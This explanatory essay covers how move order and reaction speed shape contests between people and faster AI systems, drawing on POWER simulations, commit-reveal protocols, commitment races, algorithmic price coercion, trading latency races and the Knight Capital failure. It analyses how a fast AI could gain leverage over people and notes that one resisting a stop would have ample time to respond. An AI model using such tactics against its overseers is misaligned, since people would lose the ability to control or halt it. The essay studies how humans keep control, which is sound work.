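All of these games have a clear winner and loser, but an AI system's goals might differ from ours without being opposed to them. Harris and Suo simulated this case in *Instrumental convergence* (2022) and an earlier instalment of the same series. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with different final goals tend to want the same means, such as resources and freedom of action.

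Harris and Suo model a human and an AI system as two players on a grid. First, the human learns the best plan for each of many possible goals while the AI system moves at random, as though nobody had built it yet. Harris and Suo then freeze the human's plans and let the AI system learn the best response to each one. They justify this by assuming that a powerful AI system would learn so quickly that people would seem static by comparison.

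A goal here is a list of rewards, drawn at random between 0 and 1, for every combination of positions. On a 3×3 grid each player can stand in any of nine cells, which makes 81 joint states. Harris and Suo measured how useful each state is to a player by what they call POWER:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V(s)* − *R(s)*]

*R(s)* is the reward for being in state *s* now, and *V(s)* is the expected total of present and future rewards from there, with a reward *k* steps away multiplied by γ^*k*. Subtracting the present reward, rescaling, and averaging over many possible goals gives POWER, a number between 0 and 1 that is roughly the reward per step a player can expect from then on. A state with high POWER is a good place to be for someone who doesn't yet know what they will want.

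When both players always had identical goals, their POWER was equal in every state. The human's POWER was higher with the AI system in the central cell, which allows the most moves, and the human in a corner (0.9206) than with their positions reversed (0.9139).

When the goals were independent, so that knowing one player's rewards was no help in predicting the other's, states that were good for one player tended to be bad for the other. The correlation between their POWER across states was about −0.5. The human did best in the centre with the AI system stuck in a corner, while the human's position made almost no difference to the AI system. The players couldn't block each other and could share a cell, so they conflicted only because each one's rewards depended on both players' positions. Harris and Suo then mixed identical and independent goals in different proportions, and the correlation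 in POWER rose to zero only when the correlation between the goals reached about 0.2.

The pattern recurred on a maze with 31 cells and 961 joint states. The correlation was −0.54 for players who cared mostly about the next step and −0.32 for players who looked far ahead. When Harris and Suo stopped the players from sharing a cell, the far-sighted AI system could now trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the correlation for far-sighted players fell from −0.32 to −0.45.

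Harris and Suo acknowledge that their model is highly simplified, since it gives the AI system perfect information about the human's plan and assumes the human never considers that an AI system might exist. They think the model is useful for the extreme case in which AI systems learn vastly faster than people, but much less useful for the period before that. They also warn that a correlation coefficient is too crude to measure alignment in any real application, because two sets of goals can agree on average and still clash over the outcomes that matter most.

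The human's frozen plan seems to matter more to these results than speed within any one exchange. The two players move at the same time on every step, and the AI system knows the human's next move only because it knows the human's plan, which prescribes a definite action in each state. If the human chose actions at random, the AI system would know only the odds of each one. A human who expected the AI system to respond could also choose a plan that held up better. But the AI system in these experiments is indifferent to the human, and a hostile one could do more damage. The human's POWER is therefore an estimate of how an unprepared person would fare, not a guarantee.

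In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) build something closer to an alpha guarantee into their measure of power. They propose that an AI system should try to increase people's ability to reach many different goals. When it predicts what a person will do, it assumes that the person expects the worst action that the AI system hasn't publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption because it rewards the AI system for making binding commitments, such as labelling its buttons correctly or promising to respond to certain commands in certain ways. They don't claim that people really think this way.

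Such commitments help because alpha-effectiveness requires the human to have one action that works against every reply in *B*, which is easier when *B* is smaller. If the AI system in matching pennies had to show heads, the human could move first and still guarantee a match by showing heads. Such a commitment protects the human only if the AI system can't break it after seeing the human's move.

### Hiding the move until it is too late to answer

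People can also prevent the AI system from seeing their choice in time to respond. The simplest way is to choose at random and as late as possible. An AI system that needs 100 ms to respond can't react to a coin toss that the human reveals with only 50 ms left. Tossing the coin late is safer than tossing it early and hiding the result, because an AI system can't find a choice in someone's notes or messages before they have made it.

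If the contest could end at any moment, the human has to keep tossing the coin. Suppose they toss it every 600 ms and leave it in view. The AI system guesses for the first 100 ms after each toss and plays the winning reply for the other 500, so it gains five sixths of a penny on average. To bring that gain back to zero, the human needs a device that tosses at least once every 100 ms. Differential games have a counterpart to this. *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions* (2012) proves that with suitable randomisation the order of play stops mattering even where Isaacs' condition fails. In Li and Li's version, both players make a fresh random draw for each short interval, and neither can respond to the other's draw until the next interval.

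Randomising restores only a person's average result, though. Someone who plays matching pennies a thousand times will come out roughly even, but someone who stakes something irreplaceable on a single toss has a 50% chance of losing it. Having more options to choose from at random improves those odds, as with the 100 rooms.

A more robust method comes from cryptography. In secure multiparty computation, several parties compute a result together without trusting one another. Their protocols run in rounds, and everyone is supposed to send their messages for a round before reading anyone else's. But as *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (2021) explains, cryptographers assume a "rushing" adversary, who reads the honest parties' messages for a round before choosing its own. *On the Round Complexity of Randomized Byzantine Agreement* (2019) contrasts this with a non-rushing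 adversary, who can use only messages from earlier rounds. The rushing adversary moves second in a game that looks simultaneous, so a protocol that withstands it doesn't depend on anyone's reaction time.

Matching pennies by email shows the problem. If each side simply sends "heads" or "tails", the AI system can wait for the human's message and send the opposite. Commit-then-reveal prevents this in two rounds:

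1. The human chooses a face, adds their name and a long random number, and runs the whole text through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. They send only the fingerprint. The AI system does the same with its own choice, name and random number.
2. Once both fingerprints have arrived, each side reveals its original text. The other side recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it matches.

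The fingerprint hides the choice because nobody can feasibly work backwards from it. Without the random number, the AI system could compute the fingerprints of "heads" and "tails" and see which one the human had sent. The fingerprint also binds the sender to that choice, because nobody can feasibly find a different text that produces the same fingerprint. The names stop a player who wants a match from copying the other side's fingerprint and later its text. The AI system can wait a week after receiving the human's fingerprint and still know nothing useful when it chooses. Batch auctions, which some economists recommend for stock markets, also collect sealed choices and settle them together.

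The method requires a private place to make the choice. If the AI system can read the memory of the computer that generates the random number, it can see the human's choice before the fingerprint exists. The method also works only for moves that can wait, such as a sealed bid, and not for an act like walking to a server room.

Commitments also can't force anyone to reveal. In the second round, a rushing AI system can wait for the human's text, see that it has lost, and send nothing. *Fair Coin Flipping* (2021) studies protocols in which parties may quit like this. Suppose the human and the AI system use the two coins to make a joint decision, and start again if either fails to reveal. If the AI system can quit once, it gets the result it wants three times in four, because it wins half of the first attempts and half of the repeats. If it can quit as often as it likes, it always gets the result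 it wants. Spreading the toss over many rounds can make this bias small, but two parties who don't trust each other can't remove it entirely.

In matching pennies, an easy remedy is to count silence as a loss. Both sides can leave a deposit with a third party, who pays a player's deposit to the other side if that player's text doesn't arrive in time. This works only if the third party can take something that the AI system, or its owner, would rather keep. It also penalises a player whose connection fails at the wrong moment, and the third party may be unable to tell a broken connection from a refusal.

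## Is moving second always an advantage?

Moving second is not always an advantage. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, as in matching pennies, seeing the other side's move first can never hurt. But in most dealings both sides can gain or lose together. If the side that moves first knows how the other will reply, it can then choose the move that leads to the best outcome for itself, and the side that moves second may do worse than if it hadn't seen that move.

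### Quantities, prices and Chicken

Suppose a person and an AI system each run a firm selling the same product. Each firm decides how much to make, at no cost, and sells all of it at a price of 120 minus the two firms' total output. If the person's firm makes *x* and the AI system's firm makes *y*, the AI system's firm earns *y*(120 − *x* − *y*). The AI system's best reply to *x* is *y* = (120 − *x*)/2, which maximizes those earnings.

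If neither side sees the other's output, the only stable result is for both to make 40, because 40 is the best reply to 40. The price is then 40 and each earns 1,600.

Now suppose the human fixes their output first and the AI system sees it. The human can work out the reply in advance, so their profit is

*x*(120 − *x* − (120 − *x*)/2) = *x*(60 − *x*/2)

The human's profit is largest at *x* = 60. The AI system's best reply is 30, which brings the price down to 30, so the human earns 1,800 and the AI system 900. The AI system earns 700 less than before, even though it knows more. It could still make 40, but the price would fall to 20 and it would earn only 800. It would do better if it could convincingly refuse to look at the human's output. The human would then expect it to make 40, and would earn 1,600 by making 40 but only 1,200 by making 60.

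The result is different when firms choose prices. Suppose the two products are similar but not identical, and production again costs nothing. A firm that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells 12 − 2*p* + *r* units, so its best price is 3 + *r*/4. If neither firm sees the other's price, both charge 4 and earn 32. If the human sets a price first, they know that the AI system will charge 3 + *p*/4, so their own profit is *p*(15 − 7*p*/4), which is largest at a price of about 4.29. The AI system then charges about 4.07. The human earns about 32.1 and the AI system about 33.2. Both gain because customers pay higher prices, and the AI system gains more because it slightly undercuts the human.

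Whether it is better to move first or second depends on how the follower responds. When firms compete on output, a leader can expand first and the follower will respond by producing less. When they compete on price, the follower will respond to a higher price by raising its own, but a leader that wants high prices has to raise its price first and let the follower undercut it.

Moving second is a disadvantage in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other. If one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, nothing happens, and if neither does, each loses 10. When the drivers can't see each other's choice, one stable way to play is for each to go straight with probability 1/10. Each then loses 0.1 on average, and they crash once in every hundred games. But if the human locks their steering wheel where the AI system can see it, the AI system must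 either swerve and lose 1 or go straight and lose 10. Its fast reactions don't help, because the human can no longer swerve and only the AI system can prevent the crash.

| Game | Neither sees the other's move | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing quantities | 1,600 each | 1,800 | 900 |
| Choosing prices | 32 each | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Chicken | −0.1 each, on average | +1 | −1 |

### Online shops that reprice at different speeds

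Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* gives an example of why a fast rival can make prices rise. Suppose two shops would normally charge $15, but one runs a program that always undercuts the other by $3. The slower shop can't win customers by cutting its price, because the program immediately cuts further. The slower shop may do better to charge $20 and let the faster shop charge $17.

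Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, looked for this pattern in hourly prices they collected for seven brands of allergy medicine at five large US online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. Two of the retailers could change a price within an hour. One repriced early each morning, and two repriced just after midnight each Sunday.

The fast retailers seemed to be watching the slow ones' prices. When one of the weekly retailers changed the price of a product, the fastest retailer changed its own price for it 13% more often over the next three days than it otherwise would have. For the other hourly retailer, the increase was 34%. The fastest retailer also had the lowest prices. Identical products cost about 10% more at the daily retailer and about 30% more at the weekly ones.

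To find out how much of this came from speed, Brown and MacKay fitted a model to the data and simulated all five retailers setting their prices simultaneously. Compared with that case, the differences in speed raised average prices by 5.2% and total profits by 9.6%, and reduced consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by 4.1%. All five retailers gained, but the fastest gained most. Its profits rose by 22%, compared with about 4% for the weekly retailers.

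Most of the 30% price gap seems to come from differences in the retailers' customers rather than speed, since the weekly retailers charged 32% and 36% more than the fastest one even in the simulation with simultaneous pricing. The 5.2% figure is a better guide to the effect of speed, but it may be too high because the model assumes that fast retailers respond before slow ones have sold much. In the data, the responses took two or three days out of a seven-day week.

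Brown and MacKay also show that a firm might pay to be slower. In their example, two firms each earn a profit of 1 if they reprice equally often. If one reprices twice as often, it earns 1.21 and the slower firm earns 1.08. Either firm would therefore give up as much as 21% of its profits to become faster if both were slow, and as much as 8% to become slower if both were fast, even though its rival would gain more from that second change.

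### Why the party that updates faster becomes the follower

Nobody assigned these retailers their roles. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) explains how such roles can emerge when two sides keep adapting to each other. The paper covers organisations that use a model to classify people, who change their behaviour to get a better result.

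If a spam filter's owner retrains it every couple of hours and spammers rewrite their emails once a week, the filter settles into its best reply to the current emails during the week. The clicks that the spammers count at the end of the week therefore mostly show how their emails did against the retrained filter, not the one they saw when they wrote them. Over many weeks, they learn to write the emails that lead to the retrained filter most favourable to them. Choosing a move for the reply it will produce is the leader's problem, so the spammers have become the leaders and the filter is the follower.

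If the owner updates the filter only every few months, the spammers can adapt to each version many times. The owner is now the leader and has to choose a filter that will still work after they have adapted. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, learning leads to these two results when one side updates much more often than the other. The slower side leads because its choices last longer, so neither side has to lock anything in place.

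Sometimes both sides prefer the people to move first. In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, a bank multiplies an applicant's score by a weight *w* to predict how well they will repay a loan. The right weight for honest scores is 1, but applicants can inflate their scores by up to 2 points. An applicant who inflates by *m* gains *wm*, and the bank's additional loss from prediction errors is ½[(1 − *w*)² + (*wm*)²].

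If the bank fixes its weight, every applicant inflates by the full 2 points. The bank's best weight is then only 1/5, so applicants gain 0.4 and the bank loses 0.4. If the bank instead adjusts its weight quickly, it responds to inflation of *m* with a weight of 1/(1 + *m*²). Applicants then gain *m*/(1 + *m*²), which is largest at *m* = 1, so they inflate by only 1 point. Inflating more would make the bank trust the score less. Applicants gain 0.5 and the bank loses only 0.25.

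This example leaves out that a bank could subtract the inflation from every score if everyone inflates by the same amount. That wouldn't work in the paper's other main case, in which only the people who ought to be rejected manipulate their data. Zrnic and colleagues prove that both sides still do at least as well in that case when the people move first as when they move second, and in simulations both sometimes did strictly better.

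The faster side can also lose by moving second. Zrnic and colleagues describe ride-hailing drivers who sometimes logged off together. The platform's pricing algorithm responded to the shortage by raising fares, and the drivers logged back on to earn the higher fares. The algorithm reacted far faster than the drivers could, but its reaction was predictable, so they could trigger it deliberately. People might be able to steer a much more capable AI system in the same way if it always made the best immediate reply. A system that recognised this tactic could ignore short dips in the number of drivers, but it would be slower to respond to real shortages.

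### Can the faster party choose to lead?

Having to move second can be a disadvantage, but a faster party may be able to choose whether to commit first or wait and reply, depending on which gives it the better result. An AI system with this choice would lead in the quantity game and in Chicken, and follow in the price game. In the quantity game, the human would then earn 900 instead of 1,600.

Zrnic and colleagues support part of this argument. In their model, an online platform can choose whether to move first or second by updating less or more often than its users. The users don't have this choice because they adapt at a fixed rate. Slowing down is usually easier than speeding up.

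Slowing down isn't always enough, though. Suppose the AI system in the quantity game announces that it will make 60, and the human makes 60 anyway. The price would fall to zero and neither would earn anything. If the AI system can still change its output, it will cut to 30 and earn 900, while the human earns 1,800. A human who expects this has no reason to believe the announcement. Being able to respond quickly therefore makes it harder for the AI system to lead, unless it can give that ability up.

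The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of self-binding a central idea in the study of conflict. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls first seeing as a graduate student that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He then saw this continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has less reason to hope that it will. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit Schelling with the point that a commitment works only if it is irreversible and the party making it reliably communicates it to the other side.

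A fast party can do even better by committing to a rule for replying. It then moves second in each exchange, but the other side already knows how it will reply to each possible move. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) calculate what this is worth to a firm whose program can respond instantly to a slower rival's price.

| Arrangement | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's profit | Slow firm's profit |
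|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices simultaneously | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Fast firm leads | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Fast firm follows | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Fast firm follows a committed rule | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| Both firms collude | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the rule in the fourth row, the fast firm charges 1.93 as long as the slow firm charges 2.15, and switches at once to its most profitable reply if the slow firm charges anything else. The slow firm earns 0.76 by charging 2.15, and the most it can earn at any other price is also 0.76, by charging 1.14. The fast firm earns more than it would in a cartel that split profits equally, without needing the slow firm's agreement.

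Speed alone can't achieve this. Once the slow firm has charged 2.15, the fast firm could drop its price to about 1.38 and earn about 1.44. A slow firm that expected this would never charge 2.15. So the fast firm needs a program it can't easily rewrite from one period to the next. Brown and MacKay think real firms have some commitment of this kind, since they change their pricing software much less often than the software changes prices.

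This is the best evidence that a fast party can have the advantages of both positions. But it is a calculation rather than an observation, and its basic form assumes that the slow firm cares only about its current profit. A slow firm willing to lose money for a while might refuse to go along.

### Races to commit

If commitments give an advantage, each side has a reason to commit before the other does. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this could be dangerous for advanced AI systems. The argument is about agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if fighting would be worse, however unfair the threat is. It also makes threats whenever it expects the other side to give in. Two such agents would each want to commit as early as possible.

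As with simultaneous moves, "early" is defined by what each side knows, not by clock time. An agent gains by committing before it learns of the other agent's commitment, as long as the other agent learns of the first one's commitment in time to yield. This pressures agents to commit before thinking carefully. Two agents may also commit without knowing about each other, like two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they go to war.

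One answer is to make threats unprofitable. Suppose two parties can share $10 if they agree on a split and get nothing if they don't. One commits to demanding $6, and the other thinks $5 is fair. The second party can accept 83% of the time, so that demanding $6 earns $4.98 on average, slightly less than the $5 from a fair offer. The second party then gets $3.32 on average instead of the $4 it would get by always accepting, so the policy is worthwhile only if it deters such demands. It also works poorly if the two sides disagree about what is fair.

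Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem, but there doesn't seem to be an agreed solution to them. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that a superintelligent AI system could avoid the other side's influence by committing before it simulates them. An update to the post reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument.

### Whether the slower side notices

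A commitment changes what the other side does only if that side notices it in time. In the timeline used earlier, if an AI system's commitment becomes visible at time *v*, the human needs *h* to respond, and the outcome settles at *s*, the commitment can work only if

*v* + *h* ≤ *s*

Suppose an AI system playing Chicken throws out its steering wheel 500 ms before the cars meet, and the human needs 600 ms to see this and swerve. If the human was planning to go straight, the cars crash and both drivers lose 10. The AI system's speed doesn't help, because how early it must commit depends on how long the human takes to respond. Once it commits, it can't swerve, whatever the human does. Against a company that takes a day to make decisions, it has to commit at least a day ahead.

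Speed does help an AI system stop someone else from committing first. If a person playing chicken needs three seconds to unbolt their steering wheel, an AI system can wait until it sees them start and then throw out its own wheel before they finish. The person still has time to stop unbolting and swerve. They could prevent this by unbolting the wheel out of sight, but the AI system might then throw out its wheel too, because it wouldn't know that the person had already committed.

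Even a commitment made in time may be hard to see clearly. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that the leader's advantage disappears if there is even a slight chance that the follower misreads the leader's move. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) works through Bagwell's example with numbers. Here the leader's options are labelled "firm" and "soft", and the follower's "yield" and "resist". Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

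| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader is firm** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader is soft** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader does better by being soft whatever the follower does, so if the follower sees nothing, the leader is soft, the follower resists, and both get 4. If the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, the leader can get 5 by being firm, because the follower then yields. If the follower sees the wrong move 1% of the time and is certain that the leader will be firm, the follower treats any sign of softness as a mistake and yields anyway. But the leader can then get 6 by being soft, so the follower's certainty was unjustified. If neither player chooses at random, the only stable result is that both get 4.

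This result seems too fragile to be a good guide to real behaviour. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that it depends on ruling out random choices. In Turocy's example, the leader can be firm 99% of the time, while the follower yields whenever the leader looks firm and about half the time when the leader looks soft. Neither player can then do better by changing strategy, and the leader gets about 4.99 on average. Turocy finds a stable outcome of this kind as long as the follower reads the move correctly at least three times in four.

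Huck and Müller tested the question with students in Berlin, who played a similar game for five rounds. When followers received a false signal 1% of the time, the number of leaders who made the commitment rose from 13 of 20 in the first round to 19 of 20 in the last. With false signals 10% of the time, it rose from 7 of 20 to 14 of 20. Experience made leaders more willing to commit, the opposite of what Bagwell's result would suggest.

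A follower may also have to pay to observe the leader's move. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that even a small cost can make commitment worthless. A follower who is already sure of the leader's move won't pay to check it, so the leader has no reason to stick to it. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than perfectly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that commitment can also keep its full value when followers choose how carefully to observe.

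A person can probably convince an AI system of a commitment more easily than the system can convince a person. A system that watches people closely will notice most of their commitments, so people can often move first by committing early and visibly, for example with a tripwire that they can't easily disable. People may find it much harder to tell whether an AI system's commitment is real, because they would have to understand its program and know that the system can't rewrite it.

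Repeated dealings make this easier for the AI system. In Brown and MacKay's simulations, a slow firm that set its prices by a learning rule soon came close to the coercive result in the table. A person can similarly learn from experience that a fast rival always carries out its threats, but only if they deal with it more than once.

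## What has trading shown?

An offer on a stock exchange is a visible commitment, and the trader who made it can lose money if news arrives and somebody else acts on the offer before it is withdrawn. Exchanges record messages to the millionth of a second, so researchers have measured how often this happens and how much it costs.

### How an offer becomes outdated

A market maker is a firm that keeps offers to buy and sell open on an exchange and earns the gap between the two prices. Suppose one offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.01. Anyone can accept the offer until the maker cancels it. News then arrives that makes the shares worth £10.05, so the maker wants to withdraw the offer and other traders want to accept it.

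| Time after the news | Event |
|---|---|
| 40 microseconds | A fast trader's order to buy at £10.01 reaches the exchange |
| 50 microseconds | The maker's cancellation arrives, too late |
| 250,000 microseconds | A person reacts, at the earliest |

The fast trader gained 4p a share, or £40, and the maker lost the same. The maker moved first by posting the offer, and the trader responded after seeing both the offer and the news. The maker was allowed to cancel at any time, but a cancellation took 50 microseconds, and the offer could still be accepted during that time.

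Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage. The sniper doesn't need to understand the news better than the maker. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) describes these opportunities as so mechanical and obvious that capturing one depends mainly on speed. For example, when the price of a contract on the S&P 500 share index jumps in Chicago, traders around the world race to accept outdated offers for assets whose prices usually move with it.

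Giving every firm the same speed wouldn't end the races, because exchanges process messages one at a time. If six equally fast firms see the news together and one of them has an offer outstanding, the exchange will process a rival's message first in five cases out of six.

Market makers recover these losses from their customers. If such news comes once for every 100 ordinary trades of 1,000 shares, a slow maker that loses every race has to earn an extra 40p on each ordinary trade to cover its £40 loss. A maker as fast as its five rivals loses only £33.33 on average, but by posting the offer it also gives up a one-in-six chance of being the sniper, which is worth £6.67. The total is again £40, so the fast maker has no reason to charge less than the slow one. Aquilina and colleagues use this argument to explain why slow firms can keep posting offers even though fast firms always beat them in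 a race.

### About one race a minute

Ordinary exchange data show only who won a race, because they leave out orders that arrived too late to have any effect. Aquilina and colleagues used the UK regulator's legal powers to get every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015. The messages included failed attempts to accept or cancel an offer, so the researchers could see who had lost each race and by how much.

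The average company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly later than the loser's but was processed first because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, or 44% when messages up to 3 milliseconds apart were counted as part of the same race.

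Six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for 87% of the losses, since they entered so many. Of the offers taken in races, these firms took about 80% but had posted only about 42%, so on balance the fastest firms were taking outdated offers from slower ones.

Each race was worth only about £2 on average, and about a fifth had lost money one second later, but the total is large. A £10,000 trade cost an investor a little over £3, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut that cost by 17%. In an earlier version of the paper, they put the sums at stake at about £60 million a year in the UK and $5 billion in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange, so it is much less certain than the London counts. They concluded that the cost matters to large investors, but that ordinary households needn't worry about it when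 saving for retirement.

People still handled most trades in the 1990s and early 2000s, on trading floors and at desks, but they have long since stopped competing on speed. A person who needs 250 milliseconds to react is at least 25,000 times too slow for a race decided by 10 microseconds. The move to electronic markets has mostly been good for investors because it has made trading cheaper overall, even with the sniping.

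Today's AI models are also too slow for these races. Even the small game controller mentioned earlier, at about 2 milliseconds per decision, would lose by a wide margin. Most racers are conventional algorithms that follow fixed rules, and some firms build them into hardware to save time. An AI system could help write those rules beforehand. But the London data are evidence of what speed is worth when everyone understands the situation equally well, so they can't be used to estimate how much more a faster party would gain if it also understood the situation better.

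### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

People who let machines trade for them must still be able to stop the machines. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US firm that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, failed to stop its trading machines. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the details.

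Knight was installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician missed one, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software used a setting that had once switched the old code on. When the market opened, orders with that setting reached the missed server, and the old code kept buying and selling because it didn't track which orders it had already filled.

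While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight Capital's trading system made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million. *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2013) reported that this brought the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

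Knight's staff had some warning. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the old code, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the 9:30 opening, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. That account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell which source the trades came from. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits it was supposed to help enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

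The technology team then tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempted fix, it removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This made things worse, because those servers still had the old code, and incoming orders now activated it there as well.

Knight could have disconnected the system without knowing what was wrong with it. The SEC criticised the firm for having no clear guidance on when to do that. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the trades were piling up, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at that limit could have ended the episode within a second or so.

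At Knight, slow people faced a fast machine that did not respond to what they did, since the faulty system was neither monitoring the staff nor trying to stay on. Stopping it still took them 45 minutes, most of which had little to do with human reflexes. They had to notice the problem, work out what it was, and agree on what to do, and their first theory was wrong. An AI system trying to keep trading would have had all of that time to respond.

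### Making the moves simultaneous again

Exchanges can change who gets to move second by changing how they handle messages. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, for example one every tenth of a second. A 2013 draft by Budish and colleagues had suggested one every second. Traders send in sealed orders during each interval. At the end, the exchange finds the price at which the number of shares on offer matches the number wanted, and all trades happen at that price.

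In the example above, the maker needs 50 microseconds to cancel and the sniper needs 40 to buy. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, the sniper's advantage matters only if the news arrives between 40 and 50 microseconds before an auction. If news is equally likely at any moment, the chance of that is 1 in 10,000.

A batch auction can also protect a maker who is too slow to cancel. Suppose the offer to sell 1,000 shares at £10.01 is still there when the auction runs, and five fast traders each want all 1,000. A trader who bids £10.02 will lose to one who bids £10.03, so the bids should rise until they are close to £10.05. The maker then sells at about the right price and loses almost nothing. This protects human makers too, even though they can't react within 100 milliseconds. But it depends on competition between the fast traders. If there were only one, or if all five colluded, the price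 could stay near £10.01.

A speed bump is a simpler change, in which the exchange briefly delays messages. Delaying every message by one millisecond wouldn't help the maker in the example, because the sniper's order would still arrive 10 microseconds before the cancellation. Delaying only orders that accept an existing offer would let the maker cancel in time, but a person would still be far too slow.

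*Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) mentions a more radical proposal by Kyle and Lee (2017), in which traders buy and sell gradually instead of all at once. A human market maker who was selling 10 shares a second and took 250 milliseconds to cancel would sell only two or three at the old price. But exchanges and traders would have to rebuild most of their systems.

| How the exchange works | Loss if the maker cancels in 50 microseconds | Loss if the maker is a person |
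|---|---|---|
| Processes each message as it arrives | £40 | £40 |
| Delays every message by 1 millisecond | £40 | £40 |
| Delays only orders that accept an offer | None | £40 |
| Holds an auction every 100 milliseconds | Almost always none | Almost none if fast traders compete |
| Sells the shares gradually, 10 a second | Almost none | About 10p |

### What happened when exchanges tried this

Taiwan provides the best evidence on batch auctions, because its stock exchange used them until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. According to BloombergQuint's *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time*, the exchange had held an auction every five seconds since 2014, and no other major market ran such auctions throughout the trading day.

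Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, found that the switch to continuous trading substantially increased market makers' losses to better-informed or faster traders, as the theory predicts. Other trading costs fell, which offset part of the increase. Trading volume rose, probably because of latency arbitrage. In a version from eight months earlier, they had reported that trading costs rose and that fewer shares were on offer at good prices.

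Citadel Securities, a large market maker, came to the opposite conclusion. Its *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) credits continuous trading with higher volume, narrower gaps between buying and selling prices, more stable prices, and prices that reflect news better. Citadel Securities has an interest in this conclusion, since fast market makers do well in continuous markets. Its figures may still be right, but higher volume is weak evidence of a benefit when about a fifth of London's volume came from races.

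Both analyses are harder to trust because the switch came as the pandemic was disrupting markets everywhere, though Citadel Securities tried to allow for this by using Hong Kong as a comparison. Taiwan's auctions were also fifty times further apart than the ones Budish and colleagues propose, so investors had to wait much longer to trade. An exchange that held ten auctions a second might keep most of the protection without a noticeable wait, but Taiwan's experience can't show whether it would.

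The evidence on speed bumps comes mainly from TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange that introduced one in 2015. The speed bump delayed most orders by a random one to three milliseconds but exempted certain offers from market makers. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that this arrangement raised the profits of fast market makers on Alpha at the expense of other market makers and the market as a whole.

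The exemption seems to have given those firms too much time to respond. Large investors often split an order across several exchanges. A fast market maker on Alpha could see part of the order arrive at another exchange and withdraw its own offer before the delayed part reached Alpha. The speed bump therefore let fast firms move second against investors who were simply trying to buy shares.

Other researchers found no direct effect on the gap between buying and selling prices, and *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* calls the evidence mixed. Alpha has kept a delay but replaced the random one with a fixed delay of one millisecond (TSX, 2023). Exchanges like speed bumps because they are easy to add. But a delay that applies to only some traders determines who gets to move last, so exchanges have to choose carefully whom to delay.

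### Limits and kill switches

Regulators have mostly left the races alone and concentrated on preventing accidents like Knight's. The SEC adopted the main US rule, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and it was already in force when Knight's accident happened in 2012. Knight was the first firm the SEC charged under the rule.

The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before they go out. Their systems must block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders that are clearly mistaken because the price or size is wrong or they duplicate earlier ones. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The rule doesn't specifically require a kill switch, but the SEC faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt its system when it behaved abnormally.

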